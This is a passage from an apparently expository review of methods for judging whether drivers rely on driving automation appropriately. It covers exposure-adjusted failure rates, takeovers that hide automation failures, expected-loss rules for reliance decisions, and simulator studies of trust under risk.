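Suppose every point lost in the earlier example came from lane deviations at 2 points each. The driver then failed 15 times with the automation and 6 times by hand. If the road presented five tasks per minute, there were 50 tasks with the automation on and 10 with it off. The risk of failure was 30% (15/50) with the automation and 60% (6/10) by hand, so the relative risk is 0.5. This agrees with the comparison of points per minute.

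The new definition also works over any stretch of the drive, so an analyst can calculate relative risk for the last two minutes without including a collision from the beginning. But relative risk is undefined when the driver has had no failures while driving manually, which is common over short stretches. The analyst also has to define what counts as one task. Pedestrians are easy to count, but steering is continuous, so the analyst has to count gusts or bends, or divide by minutes instead.

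Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest that studies without rewards for completed tasks, such as the leader-follower experiment, can count only the penalties. This would bring back the exposure flaw in the experiment that revealed it and carry it into the trust score they build from relative risk. Dividing the penalties in each mode by the minutes spent in that mode avoids the flaw and requires no rewards.

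### When failures are rare

Sorting by context leaves few failures in each group, and often none. Suppose a lane-keeping system gets through 60 sharp bends without a failure. Its observed failure rate is zero, but a system that fails in 5% of such bends would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of doing the same. By the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 bends.

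If the driver fails in 2% of the same bends, the analyst can't tell from these data whether the driver or the system is better. Showing that the system's failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 reasonably independent bends without a failure. Sixty passes through the same bend in the same weather provide much less information about bends in general than one pass through each of sixty different bends.

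One remedy is to count milder errors. A system whose lane error never exceeds 0.65 m in 60 bends may still have errors above 0.25 m in 12 of them, which is enough for a rough comparison. This only helps if the milder errors correlate with the serious ones, and drivers who cut corners on purpose are an exception.

Another remedy is to borrow information from similar contexts. Suppose the system fails in 3% of all bends, and the analyst gives that figure the weight of 20 extra bends. For the 60 sharp bends without a failure, the estimate becomes (0.03 × 20 + 0)/(20 + 60), or 0.75%, which is more believable than zero. But borrowing also lowers the estimate where the automation is bad. With two failures in 10 bends in heavy rain, the estimate falls from 20% to 8.7%. When the analyst suspects that a context is unusual, collecting more data from it is better.

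### Failures that takeovers hide

A driver who takes over in time prevents a failure that would have counted against the automation, so the automation appears to perform better when drivers are better at spotting trouble.

Wang and Zhou's takeover data suggest how this distorts the scores. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, TTC fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, average TTC reached its minimum about 1.2 s after disengagement. If an analyst assigns every unsafe moment to whoever is in control at the time, many of these moments count against the driver, even though the automation brought the car into the situation.

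The lower TTC may not be the automation's fault, because a car that is closing in keeps getting closer until the brakes take effect, and the driver may also have reacted late. The moment of disengagement also doesn't cleanly separate the automation's actions from the driver's. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on. It makes sense to score the seconds around each takeover separately and to attribute the hazard to the driver or the automation, depending on which was in control when it began.

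Upper and lower bounds on the failure rate can show whether the hidden failures matter. Suppose the automation meets 200 hazards, handles 180, fails at 4, and the driver takes over in the other 16. The failure rate is 4/200, or 2%, if all 16 would have ended well without the takeover, and 20/200, or 10%, if all would have ended badly. If the driver fails at 12% of such hazards, the automation is better either way. If the driver fails at 5%, which is better depends on what would have happened in those 16 cases.

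Simulation can narrow the range. With the simulation method of de Gelder and colleagues, the analyst can start from the recorded moment of takeover and let a model of the automation continue driving.

Wang and Zhou instead simulate how a person would have driven while the automation was on. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over. In the model, drivers brake in response to looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap (the inverse of TTC), and they brake harder at higher speeds and shorter gaps. Over five seconds, the model's typical error in the gap was 1.34 m, which is accurate enough to distinguish a comfortable gap from a dangerous one, but not a near miss from a light collision.

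They then took the period before the takeover and simulated one second of human driving from the same starting point, with the lead vehicle moving as recorded. Takeovers were more likely when the real car had more looming than the simulated one, meaning that the automation let the car close in faster than a person would have. This is evidence that takeovers tend to remove moments in which the automation was doing worse than a person, so leaving those moments out would overstate its performance.

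### Drivers choose the easy stretches

Even without takeovers, a raw comparison unfairly favors the automation when drivers use it mainly on easy roads. In the next invented example, the automation performs worse than the driver on both straights and bends, but the driver uses it on most of the straights and hardly any of the bends.

| Context | Minutes on | Points per minute, on | Minutes off | Points per minute, off |
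|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straights | 45 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Bends | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| All | 46 | 3.2 | 14 | 5.9 |

Overall, the automation seems to lose points only about half as fast as the driver. This comparison already corrects for exposure, so dividing by minutes or tasks is not enough.

Matching by context solves the problem in this example. The automation loses 1.5 times as many points per minute as the driver on straights and 1.25 times as many in bends. To get a single figure, the analyst can apply the automation's rates and the driver's rates to the whole trip, which has 50 minutes of straights and 10 minutes of bends. The automation would lose 250 points and the driver 180, a ratio of about 1.4.

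Matching corrects only for differences that the log records. A driver may take over because of low sun or a cyclist who looks unsteady, and if the log records neither, those moments are grouped with easier ones. Matching also requires data from both modes in every context. The single minute of automation in bends is too little to support a score of 10 points per minute, and if the driver had never used automation there, there would be no data from which to calculate a score.

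Fixed-control drives avoid both problems. Each driver completes the course once with the automation always on and once by hand, in random order so that practice doesn't favour either. The experimenter uses these drives to score performance, and judges people's decisions from separate drives in which they choose freely. In a simulator, the experimenter can also forbid takeovers, which reveals the failures that drivers would otherwise prevent.

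On public roads, this is only partly possible. For more than 200 hours of the data used by Wang, Wang and colleagues, drivers in Florida were encouraged to use lane-keeping assist as much as they could without breaking the law or creating a hazard. This makes the data less skewed towards easy stretches of road, but the exception for hazards leaves out some of the situations where an analyst most needs a score.

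Replaying the same recorded situation with each controller also makes the comparison fair, if the models are accurate. Replay becomes less reliable the longer it runs, because the other road users keep following their recorded paths. A real driver behind the car would react if it braked earlier than it did in the recording.

### Predicting failures during the drive

All these scores are averages over similar situations. Some recent methods instead try to predict whether the automation is about to fail.

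*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's open-source automated driving system. The monitor reads Apollo's internal signals: the objects it detects, their predicted paths, its own planned path, and its steering and braking commands. A small neural network uses the last ten time steps of these signals to estimate the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. The tests took place in a simulator with no driver, so no takeovers could hide the system's failures.

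The table shows the share of unsafe time steps that the monitor detected, with the warning threshold set to give false alarms in about 5% of safe time steps. An unsafe time step is one within three seconds of a collision.

| Method | Car cuts in on a highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Monitor | 47.0% | 76.3% |
| Monitor after retraining | 53.9% | 77.6% |

To retrain the monitor, Cheng and colleagues searched for simulated situations in which it made mistakes and added them to its training data. Among the collisions that the original monitor detected, its warnings came an average of 2.31 s ahead on the highway and 2.48 s ahead at the intersection, compared with 1.22 and 1.31 s for TTC. A driver who needs more than a second to start braking would have little time left even with the monitor, and they acknowledge that a three-second horizon does not guarantee enough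 time to intervene.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A 5% false alarm rate means three minutes of false warnings in every hour of safe driving. With the threshold set for a 1% rate, the original monitor detected only 17.6% of unsafe time steps on the highway and 54.3% at the intersection. Collisions were also common in the test, occurring in 25 of the 100 highway runs and 92 of the 177 intersection runs. Even so, only about a fifth of the highway warnings at the 5% setting were correct. Collisions are far rarer on real roads, so almost all warnings there would be false.

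Takeovers are common enough to study on real roads. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can predict them from recordings inside and outside the car, along with data on its speed, controls and surroundings. With access to the driver's steering and pedal inputs, the best model caught 28% of takeovers with one false alarm per hour. Without those inputs, and with recordings that ended at least a second before the driver acted, no model caught more than 2%, so the models had mostly been detecting takeovers that were already under way.

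The study also tested the predictor built into openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which estimates the probability that the system will disengage. Its average precision was 0.29, compared with 0.12 for guessing and 0.77 for a model trained on the study's data with access to the driver's inputs. These figures are rough because only five test routes had the necessary logs.

A predicted takeover is weaker evidence of poor performance than a predicted collision, because drivers may take over just to make a turn. A collision monitor like the one for Apollo is therefore more promising for scoring, but it gives only a ranking until someone checks its output against observed failure rates. The monitor also uses signals that the driver can't see. If it detects that the system has lost track of a car ahead while the road looks clear to the driver, leaving the automation on may be the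 worse option but still a reasonable choice.

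## Deciding whether each act of reliance was appropriate

The last step is to compare the driver's choice with the performance scores for the automation and the driver in the same kind of situation. Gremillion and colleagues did this with the leader-follower data, using estimates of momentary risk and agent performance to identify behaviour that might reflect inappropriate trust. Their abstract doesn't give the formulas or the cutoff between appropriate and inappropriate trust.

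Gremillion and colleagues also found that features of the course largely determined when drivers used the assistant, and they interpreted the declining use of the poorer version as declining trust. Using a poor assistant less is sensible on average, but the decline doesn't show whether drivers gave it up at the right moments, and judging that requires an explicit rule.

### A rule based on expected loss

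The following rule is an illustration, not Gremillion and colleagues' formula. It needs four numbers, all for the same kind of moment:

- *a* is the chance of an error that the driver doesn't catch while the automation is on.
- *h* is the chance of an error when the driver steers by hand.
- *c* is the cost of an error.
- *w* is the effort that the automation saves, in the same units as the cost.

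Relying on the automation has an expected loss of *a* × *c*. Driving by hand has an expected loss of *h* × *c* + *w*, because the driver also has to do the work. Relying is therefore right when:

(*a* − *h*) × *c* < *w*

In this example, the automation errs with probability *a* = 0.02, the driver errs with probability *h* = 0.01, and driving manually takes effort worth *w* = 0.5 points. If an error means leaving the lane, a loss of 2 points, relying on the automation adds 0.02 points of expected loss and saves 0.5 points of effort, so it is appropriate. If an error means hitting a pedestrian, a loss of 100 points, relying adds 1 point of expected loss for the same saving, so it is inappropriate. The two options are equally good when an error means a loss of 50 points.

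If *w* is zero, the penalty for an error cancels out and the rule becomes *a* < *h*. Risk then doesn't change which option is better, only how much a wrong choice matters. With the same error rates in both cases, wrongly relying loses an average of 0.02 points when the penalty for an error is 2 points, and 1 point when it is 100. So danger alone is no reason to take over. A driver who is more likely than the automation to hit a pedestrian should leave the automation on, and this matters more as the stakes rise.

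This conclusion assumes that an error does the same harm whether the person or the automation makes it, which isn't true if, say, the automation brakes early and hits things at a lower speed. Dangerous moments are also often difficult ones, so *a* and *h* may both change as risk rises.

When several kinds of error are possible, the analyst adds up the differences in expected loss between the automation and the driver. Suppose the automation leaves the lane in 5% of gusts and the driver in 20%, but the automation hits a pedestrian in 0.6% and the driver in 0.1%. Relying on the automation reduces the expected loss from lane errors by 0.3 points and raises the expected loss from collisions by 0.5 points, a net increase of 0.2 points. Relying also saves the driver 0.5 points of effort, so it is appropriate only if the analyst counts that effort.

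Whether effort should count is partly a moral question, because the driver saves the effort while the pedestrian bears the risk. An analyst interested in road safety should at least include the harm to everyone in *c* and report the verdict with and without *w*. The leader-follower experiment gave no points for saved effort, so *w* is zero if one judges those drivers only by their scores.

### Monitoring as a third option

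The chance of an uncaught error depends on the driver as well as the automation, so a driver can reduce it by monitoring the automation, without taking over. *Framework for Understanding the Driver's Trust in Automation* (Cho and Hansman, 2018) includes monitoring in a "decision matrix" based on how reliable the driver thinks the automation is and how serious the driver thinks the consequences would be if it behaved unreliably. Each cell leads to one of three decisions: use the automation, use it with monitoring, or don't use it.

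Expected losses follow a similar pattern. Suppose the automation makes an error in 4% of moments. A driver who glances at the road occasionally catches half of these errors. One who watches closely catches 70%, but this takes 0.2 points of effort. Driving by hand has a 1% error rate and takes 0.5 points of effort. The table shows the expected loss in points for each option.

| Cost of an error | Automation, occasional glances | Automation, close monitoring | Manual |
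|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Under the rule with only two options, the driver should take over when an error loses 100 points. Watching closely, a third option, is slightly better than taking over.

Cho and Hansman attribute inappropriate decisions to drivers misjudging the automation's reliability, the consequences, or both. An analyst could place each moment in the matrix twice, once using the driver's judgments and once using measured values, to identify which judgment was wrong. But the matrix does not account for the driver's ability, so a poor driver who follows it may reject unreliable automation that still drives better than they do.

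Liu and Hiraoka's *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* defines over-trust as a driver trusting a system that can't cope with the driving task. This definition has the same gap. On black ice that neither the system nor the driver can handle, a driver's trust may count as over-trust even though taking over wouldn't help.

Liu and Hiraoka also explain that nobody in the car can check both conditions directly, because the driver doesn't fully know the system's limits and the system can't measure the driver's trust. They conclude that a third party has to judge, which could be the driver looking back afterwards or a monitoring system that estimates both conditions. Their example is an early form of adaptive cruise control that can't bring the car to a stop. A camera could film the driver's foot from when the car ahead starts slowing until the cruise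 control reaches its minimum speed. If the foot isn't ready to brake, the driver may be expecting the car to stop by itself. This case is unusually clear because the system's limit is an exact speed, whereas in a gust or a sharp bend the analyst has only a probability of failure.

### Detecting poor choices as they happen

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) defines over-trust as choosing the automation when the person would be more likely to succeed by hand, and under-trust as working by hand when the automation would be more likely to succeed. These definitions match the expected-loss rule when failure is equally bad whether the person or the automation does the task, and effort is ignored.

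They tested it online with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either inspected the road image themselves or left it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time after a thunderstorm began, six checkpoints in. People who inspected the images themselves during the storm were right 86% of the time, so judging by accuracy alone, participants should have stopped using the drone's inspection. The program flagged over-trust if a participant chose the worse option and had also done so at one or more of the previous two checkpoints. It then showed a cue to everyone except a control group.

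Among the 116 people who got far enough to be included, the control group hardly changed its behaviour. It inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm, although the screen displayed the drone's reliability throughout. The group that saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" increased its manual inspections from 17% to 63%. This group was also better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. Its accuracy in the storm was 72%, against 60% for the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* reports a further experiment with 70 people and the same kind of task, in which a simple cue also helped those who under-trusted the drone.

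However, the rule did not account for the time that automation saves. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The experimenters expected each one to take 10 seconds to reach, plus 10 seconds to inspect automatically or 15 by hand. At that pace, participants could inspect at most 14 checkpoints by hand and still finish. But 16 of the checkpoints were in the storm, so anyone who wanted to finish had to use the drone for at least two of them, which would count as mistakes under the rule.

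Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for such motives by multiplying the person's chance of success by a coefficient, γ, which is below 1 for someone who would rather not do the task. But the right γ depends on the stakes. To match the expected-loss rule in the driving example, γ would have to be about 0.75 where an error loses 2 points and 0.995 where it loses 100. If γ were 0.75 everywhere, relying on automation that hits a quarter of the pedestrians it meets would count as appropriate. Subtracting a fixed amount for effort, as the expected-loss rule does, avoids this problem.

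### Four outcomes

Comparing the driver's choice with the better option gives four possible outcomes:

| | Automation was better | Manual was better |
|---|---|---|
| Driver relied | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Driver steered by hand | Under-reliance | Appropriate manual control |

Two drivers can make the right choice equally often and have opposite problems. Suppose drivers C and D each decide 100 times whether to rely on the automation, and the automation is the better option in 50 of those cases.

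| | Driver C | Driver D |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 50 | 30 |
| Under-reliance | 0 | 20 |
| Over-reliance | 20 | 0 |
| Appropriate manual control | 30 | 50 |
| Right decisions | 80% | 80% |

Driver C needs to learn where the automation is weak, and Driver D needs to learn where it is reliable. A general warning not to rely on automation might help C but would probably make D's decisions about when to rely on it worse.

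Reporting only one kind of mistake is also misleading. Of the 22 studies of AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. A study that measured only over-reliance would find nothing wrong with Driver D.

The number of mistakes should be divided by the number of chances to make them. Driver C over-relied in 20 of the 50 moments when manual driving was better, or 40%. If manual driving had been better in only 20 of the 100 moments, a driver who never switched the automation off would also have been right 80% of the time, but would have over-relied in all 20 of them.

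### Weighing the mistakes

Counting wrong choices gives a needless takeover on an empty road the same weight as ignoring a pedestrian. A better measure is the extra expected loss from each choice, which is the expected loss of the option chosen minus that of the better option. It is zero for a right choice.

With the numbers from the original example, each wrong decision to rely on the automation near a pedestrian loses 0.5 points: 1 point of added danger minus 0.5 points of effort saved. Each stretch driven manually without need, where an error would lose only 2 points, loses 0.48 points. If all of C's mistakes are wrong decisions to rely near a pedestrian and all of D's are needless manual driving, C loses 10 points and D loses 9.6. Over-reliance is therefore not always much worse than under-reliance. But if the automation hits 6% of pedestrians instead of 2%, each of C's mistakes loses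 4.5 points, for a total loss of 90.

The separate counts should be reported alongside the total, because D's losses come from unnecessary work and C's from danger to other people. Readers who disagree with the value placed on effort will want to see each count.

Signal detection theory helps to explain where such mistakes come from. *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019) applied it to trust. For reliance, the signal can be a moment when the driver should take over. *Sensitivity* is how well the driver distinguishes these moments from others, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the driver needs before acting. C and D have the same sensitivity (a *d*′ of about 2.6, after a standard correction for the zeros in the table). Their criteria are equally far from neutral but in opposite directions, so C is slow to take over and D is quick to.

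A neutral criterion is not necessarily the best one. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and on the costs and benefits of each response. If *P* is the share of moments that call for a takeover, the standard formula is:

best criterion = (1 − *P*)/*P* × (cost of a needless takeover / cost of a missed takeover)

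The result is how many times more likely the evidence must be in a moment that calls for a takeover than in one that doesn't before the driver should take over. If 10% of moments call for a takeover, a needless takeover loses 0.48 points and a missed one loses 4.5, the best criterion is 0.96, which is almost neutral. If a missed takeover loses 45 points, the criterion falls to about 0.1, and the driver should take over even when the evidence points fairly strongly the other way. A driver who can't tell the two kinds of moment apart very well will then rightly make many needless takeovers. Driver D's 20 mistakes may be the result of sensible caution.

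An analyst also shouldn't expect people to reach the statistical ideal. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), people using an automated aid fell well short of the sensitivity they could have achieved by optimally combining its judgments with their own.

### Relying too much or at the wrong times

Driver B, from the beginning, had the automation on for 80% of the trip, which was the right amount, but chose the wrong minutes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems for people who receive AI advice. They compare a person's actual result with three others:

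- The *baseline* is the better of always following the AI and always following the human.
- The *benchmark* is the result of making the best available choice every time.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best result possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from relying too much or too little. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual result is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from relying at the wrong times. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, so a loss of 1 equals everything the person could have gained over the baseline by choosing well.

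The method also works for driving if estimates of manual performance take the place of the person's own answers. Suppose the automation loses 1 point per minute on easy stretches and 8 on hard ones, while the driver loses 3 and 4. For the trip with 48 easy minutes and 12 hard ones, the results are:

| Choice | Points lost | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A (automation only on easy stretches) | 96 | 0 | 0 |
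| Automation always on | 144 | 1 | 0 |
| Driver B | 168 | 0 | 1.5 |

Driver B would have done better to leave the automation on for the whole trip. B's entire loss comes from using it at the wrong times, so advice to use it more often or less often would not address the cause.

Guo and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People accepted its advice more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

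In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that choosing well when to follow it could hardly improve on always following it. Similarly, if the automation in a driving study outperforms the driver throughout, a driver who judges every moment carefully will behave the same as one who never considers turning it off. To distinguish them, an experiment needs some moments when the automation would perform better and some when the driver would.

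### A lucky outcome does not make a decision right

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* gives two common definitions of over-reliance: adopting a system's output when it is wrong, and delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Only the first definition necessarily depends on the outcome.

In the pedestrian example, the automation hits 2% of pedestrians and the driver hits 1%, so relying on the automation is the wrong choice. If drivers rely on it in 1,000 such moments, about 980 end well, and an analyst who judges by outcomes would approve all 980 wrong choices. If drivers steer by hand in another 1,000, about 10 end in a collision, and the analyst would condemn 10 good decisions. Analysts need outcomes from many moments to estimate *a* and *h*, but they can learn very little about whether a decision was right from its outcome alone.

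Guo and colleagues point out that judging reliance by outcomes leads to a contradiction. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 60%, and the person can't tell when the AI is wrong. The person's best policy is to accept all the AI's advice. Every remaining mistake then comes from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition calls over-reliance, even though relying less would lead to more mistakes.

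Raees and Papangelis reviewed 10 studies that take what they call the traditional view, in which accepting wrong advice always counts as over-reliance, even if the person would have been wrong anyway. Another 10 studies in their review leave those cases unclassified. The expected-loss rule differs from both approaches. If the automation and the driver are equally likely to fail, the driver may as well rely on the automation and save the effort.

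Measuring regret does not solve the problem if the best choice is defined with hindsight. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) defines miscalibration as the reward a team could have earned with the best decisions minus the reward it did earn. It defines perfect calibration as being able to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the automation fails in 2% of hazards and the driver in 5%, independently of each other. Given these rates, a driver who always relies on the automation makes the best choice every time. Over 1,000 hazards, the automation would still fail about 20 times, and the measure would count about 19 of those failures as miscalibration because the driver would have coped.

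Henrique and Santos note that their measure applies only to past decisions, and add an indicator that estimates the best choice before the outcome is known. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which option tends to give the most reward in each context. On data from three earlier studies, its choices would have produced 10 to 38% more reward than the participants' choices did. This indicator is more useful than the measure for judging reliance.

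### Over-trust events and the time to decide

*Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) models drivers' decisions carefully, but it also has the problem of judging by outcomes. It defines an over-trust event as one where the driver trusts the automation and it fails, and an under-trust event as one where the driver distrusts it and it succeeds.

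Ding and colleagues had 30 people each watch 240 simulated driving scenes. After each scene, participants had six seconds to press a button for trust or distrust, and then saw whether the automation completed the task. Its overall reliability was 90%, 70% or 50%, depending on the block of trials. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a limit for either trust or distrust. The model predicts both what people decide and how long they take. The probability of an over-trust event by time *t* is the probability that the driver has decided to trust by then, multiplied by the automation's failure rate. For under-trust, it is the probability that the driver has decided to distrust by then, multiplied by the success rate.

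When the automation was 70% reliable and difficulty was medium, drivers eventually trusted it 79.1% of the time. Under the model, the probability of over-trust is therefore 23.7% (0.791 × 0.3), and the probability of under-trust is 14.6% (0.209 × 0.7).

Neither figure shows how often drivers chose badly. Participants earned 10 points for trusting automation that succeeded and lost 10 for trusting automation that failed. They earned 5 for distrusting automation that failed and nothing for distrusting automation that succeeded. With these payoffs, trusting is the better choice whenever reliability is above 60%. At 70%, it earns 4 points on average, compared with 1.5 for distrusting. A participant who trusted every time would therefore have chosen best and had an over-trust probability of 30%, higher than the participants' 23.7%. At 50% reliability, the best choice is always to distrust, which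 would give an under-trust probability of 50%. (Reliability also fell with difficulty within each block, so distrust could be right in the hardest scenes even when the overall figure was 70%.)

The calculation also assumes that drivers' decisions are independent of whether the automation will succeed, so it doesn't account for any ability to anticipate failures. If drivers trusted the automation just as often but distrusted it only in scenes where it was about to fail, their over-trust rate would be 9.1% and there would be no under-trust events.

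The model's main advantage over the other rules is that it includes time. But an analyst needs to change it before applying it to a moving car, where the automation stays on while the driver decides whether to trust it. Suppose that after two seconds, 40% of drivers have decided to trust the automation, 10% have decided not to, and 50% are undecided. With a 30% failure rate, the formula gives an over-trust probability of 12%. But the automation is still driving for the 90% who haven't decided against it, so the probability that it is on and fails is 27%.

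### What the driver could have known

The better option may depend on something the driver can't see. Suppose low sun blinds the car's camera in 5% of the moments when a pedestrian is near. The automation hits 10% of pedestrians in those moments and 0.3% otherwise, while the driver hits 1% in either case. Manual driving is therefore better during glare. But if the driver can't tell when the camera is blinded, they can only compare average rates, and the automation's average of about 0.8% is lower than their own 1%. Relying on the automation is then the reasonable choice every time, including during glare.

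Both verdicts are useful, for different purposes. An engineer deciding when the car should request a takeover needs to know which option was better. Someone judging the driver should average the automation's performance over all the situations that the driver couldn't tell apart. They should assume the driver knew whatever a driver doing their job would have noticed. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road, so a driver who missed a pedestrian because they were watching a video should be judged as if they had seen the pedestrian.

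Drivers in the leader-follower experiment could learn how reliable the assistant was only by trying it, so using an unreliable one during the first minute was not clearly a mistake. Judging each moment alone ignores the value of what drivers learn this way. It makes sense to report the first minutes separately.

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) judge drivers' decisions by what the drivers know and value. They asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from possible decisions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions on a 21-point scale. They weighted each rating by the probability that the car's suggestion was right or wrong. For example, suppose the car suggests swerving and is right 80% of the time. If a driver rates swerving at +9 when the hazard is real and −2 when it isn't, swerving scores 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. They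 count a decision as good if no other option scores higher, whatever the outcome.

In simulator studies, drivers with more than 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best score. Drivers with less time tended to choose the safer option regardless of what the car suggested. A low score may therefore mean that the driver had too little time to think, not that they misjudged the automation. If the score is based on drivers' own ratings, someone who cares little about hitting a pedestrian could score well while driving dangerously.

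An analyst can also judge the driver too harshly by defining situations too narrowly. If every moment counts as unique, the "best" option in each is the one that would have turned out well, so the analyst is again judging with hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark calculated this way as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and use separate data to check that the groups aren't too small.

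### Leaving some decisions undecided

Estimates of *a* and *h* are often too rough to support a verdict. As with rough crash probabilities, a verdict is safe only if it holds for every plausible value of *a* − *h*. Suppose this difference is between 0 and 3 percentage points, and the effort saved is again worth 0.5 points. If an error does 2 points of harm, relying adds at most 0.06 points of danger. That is less than the 0.5 points saved, so relying is right across the whole range. If an error does 100 points of harm, relying adds between 0 and 3 points of danger, which could be more or less than 0.5, so the case should be left undecided. If the range were 1 to 4 percentage points, relying would add at least 1 point of danger at that level of harm, so it would be wrong across the whole range.

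The range should be for the difference between the two error rates, not for each rate separately. If the automation and the driver faced the same simulated hazards, a difficult set would raise both rates, so the analyst may know the difference more precisely than either rate. Guo and colleagues obtain such ranges by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many random samples of the data. In a driving study, the analyst should sample drivers, keeping all of each driver's data, rather than individual seconds.

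Undecided cases have to stay in the results. If a driver has 60 right decisions, 10 wrong ones and 30 undecided, the share of right decisions lies between 60% and 90%. Leaving out the undecided cases gives 86%, which looks more precise but may describe only the easy parts of the drive, such as empty, straight roads. Decisions near pedestrians are the most likely to be undecided, because failures there are rare and hard to estimate.

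## How drivers respond when risk and reliability are varied

Experimenters can set the danger of a drive and the reliability of its automation, then check whether drivers rely on the automation less when danger rises or reliability falls. A drop in reliance doesn't by itself show that the drivers chose well. Suppose automation fails at 1% of hazards in sunshine and 4% in heavy rain, and drivers take over more often in the rain. This is right for a driver who fails at 2% of hazards in sunshine and 3% in rain, but wrong for one who fails at 2% and 8%, because the automation is then safer in both conditions. Both drivers take over more often in the rain, so an analyst can't tell which is right without knowing how well each drives by hand.

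The leader-follower experiment included a manual drive. Later studies by groups in Austria, Michigan and Los Angeles did not, so they can show at most that reliance changed in a plausible direction.

### Riskier drives

Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people drive the same 33 km of motorway three times with Level 3 automation, for about 15 minutes each time. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety, and nobody told them the system's limits. The first drive took place in sunshine with reliable automation. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the experimenters said that half of each driver's pay depended on driving performance. (Everyone received the full amount in the end.)

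| Average | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of gaze on the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Trust and both forms of reliance fell, and Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. That is probably right for monitoring, since drivers have good reason to watch a car that swerves in the rain and miss only the video by doing so. The extra takeovers are harder to judge because the swerves were slight, rain also makes manual driving harder, and the study had no manual drive for comparison. The count of takeovers also doesn't show when they happened or how long they lasted. The car swerved four times and drivers took over about three times, so they may have reacted to most of the swerves, or they may have taken over between them for no good reason.

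The high-risk drive always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order can't explain the result, because trust usually grows with use. A bigger problem is that the high-risk drive changed three things at once. The rain made the road more dangerous, the swerves made the automation worse, and the threat of having to pay made errors more expensive.

A simulator study at the University of Michigan varied danger on the road separately from faults in the automation. In *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior*, Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested 37 drivers in good or poor visibility, with reliable or unreliable alarms. *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes the design of what appears to be the same experiment. The car kept its lane and speed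 but couldn't steer around stopped vehicles. About eight seconds before each one, an alarm signaled whether the driver should take over. Meanwhile, drivers earned a point for each letter Q they found among Os on a touchscreen and lost 25 points for each collision or emergency stop. Fog cut visibility from about 300 m to 150 m, or from 14 seconds of travel to 7.

Fog had no significant effect on trust. This may be appropriate, because fog made the road harder to see but didn't make the simulated car drive worse. Drivers who trusted the car more tended to watch the road less, but this tendency was weaker in fog. Either trusting drivers became more careful or distrustful ones watched less. It is not obvious which would have been better. In clear weather, a driver watching the road could see a stopped car several seconds before the alarm. In fog, the alarm sounded just before the car came into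 view, so watching the road gave no earlier warning.

If poor visibility alone leaves trust unchanged, the swerves may account for much of the fall in trust that Ebinger and colleagues found. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different simulators, weather and tasks.

In another Michigan experiment, Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust*, found that 80 participants perceived more risk on curvy roads than on straight ones, and that higher perceived risk was associated with lower trust. They also write that automation errors damage trust more on risky roads, but they report no test comparing the effect of an error on curvy roads with its effect on straight ones. When planning the study, Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, had predicted the opposite,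 that errors would damage trust more on straight roads, where people expect the automation to cope.

### False alarms, misses and silent failures

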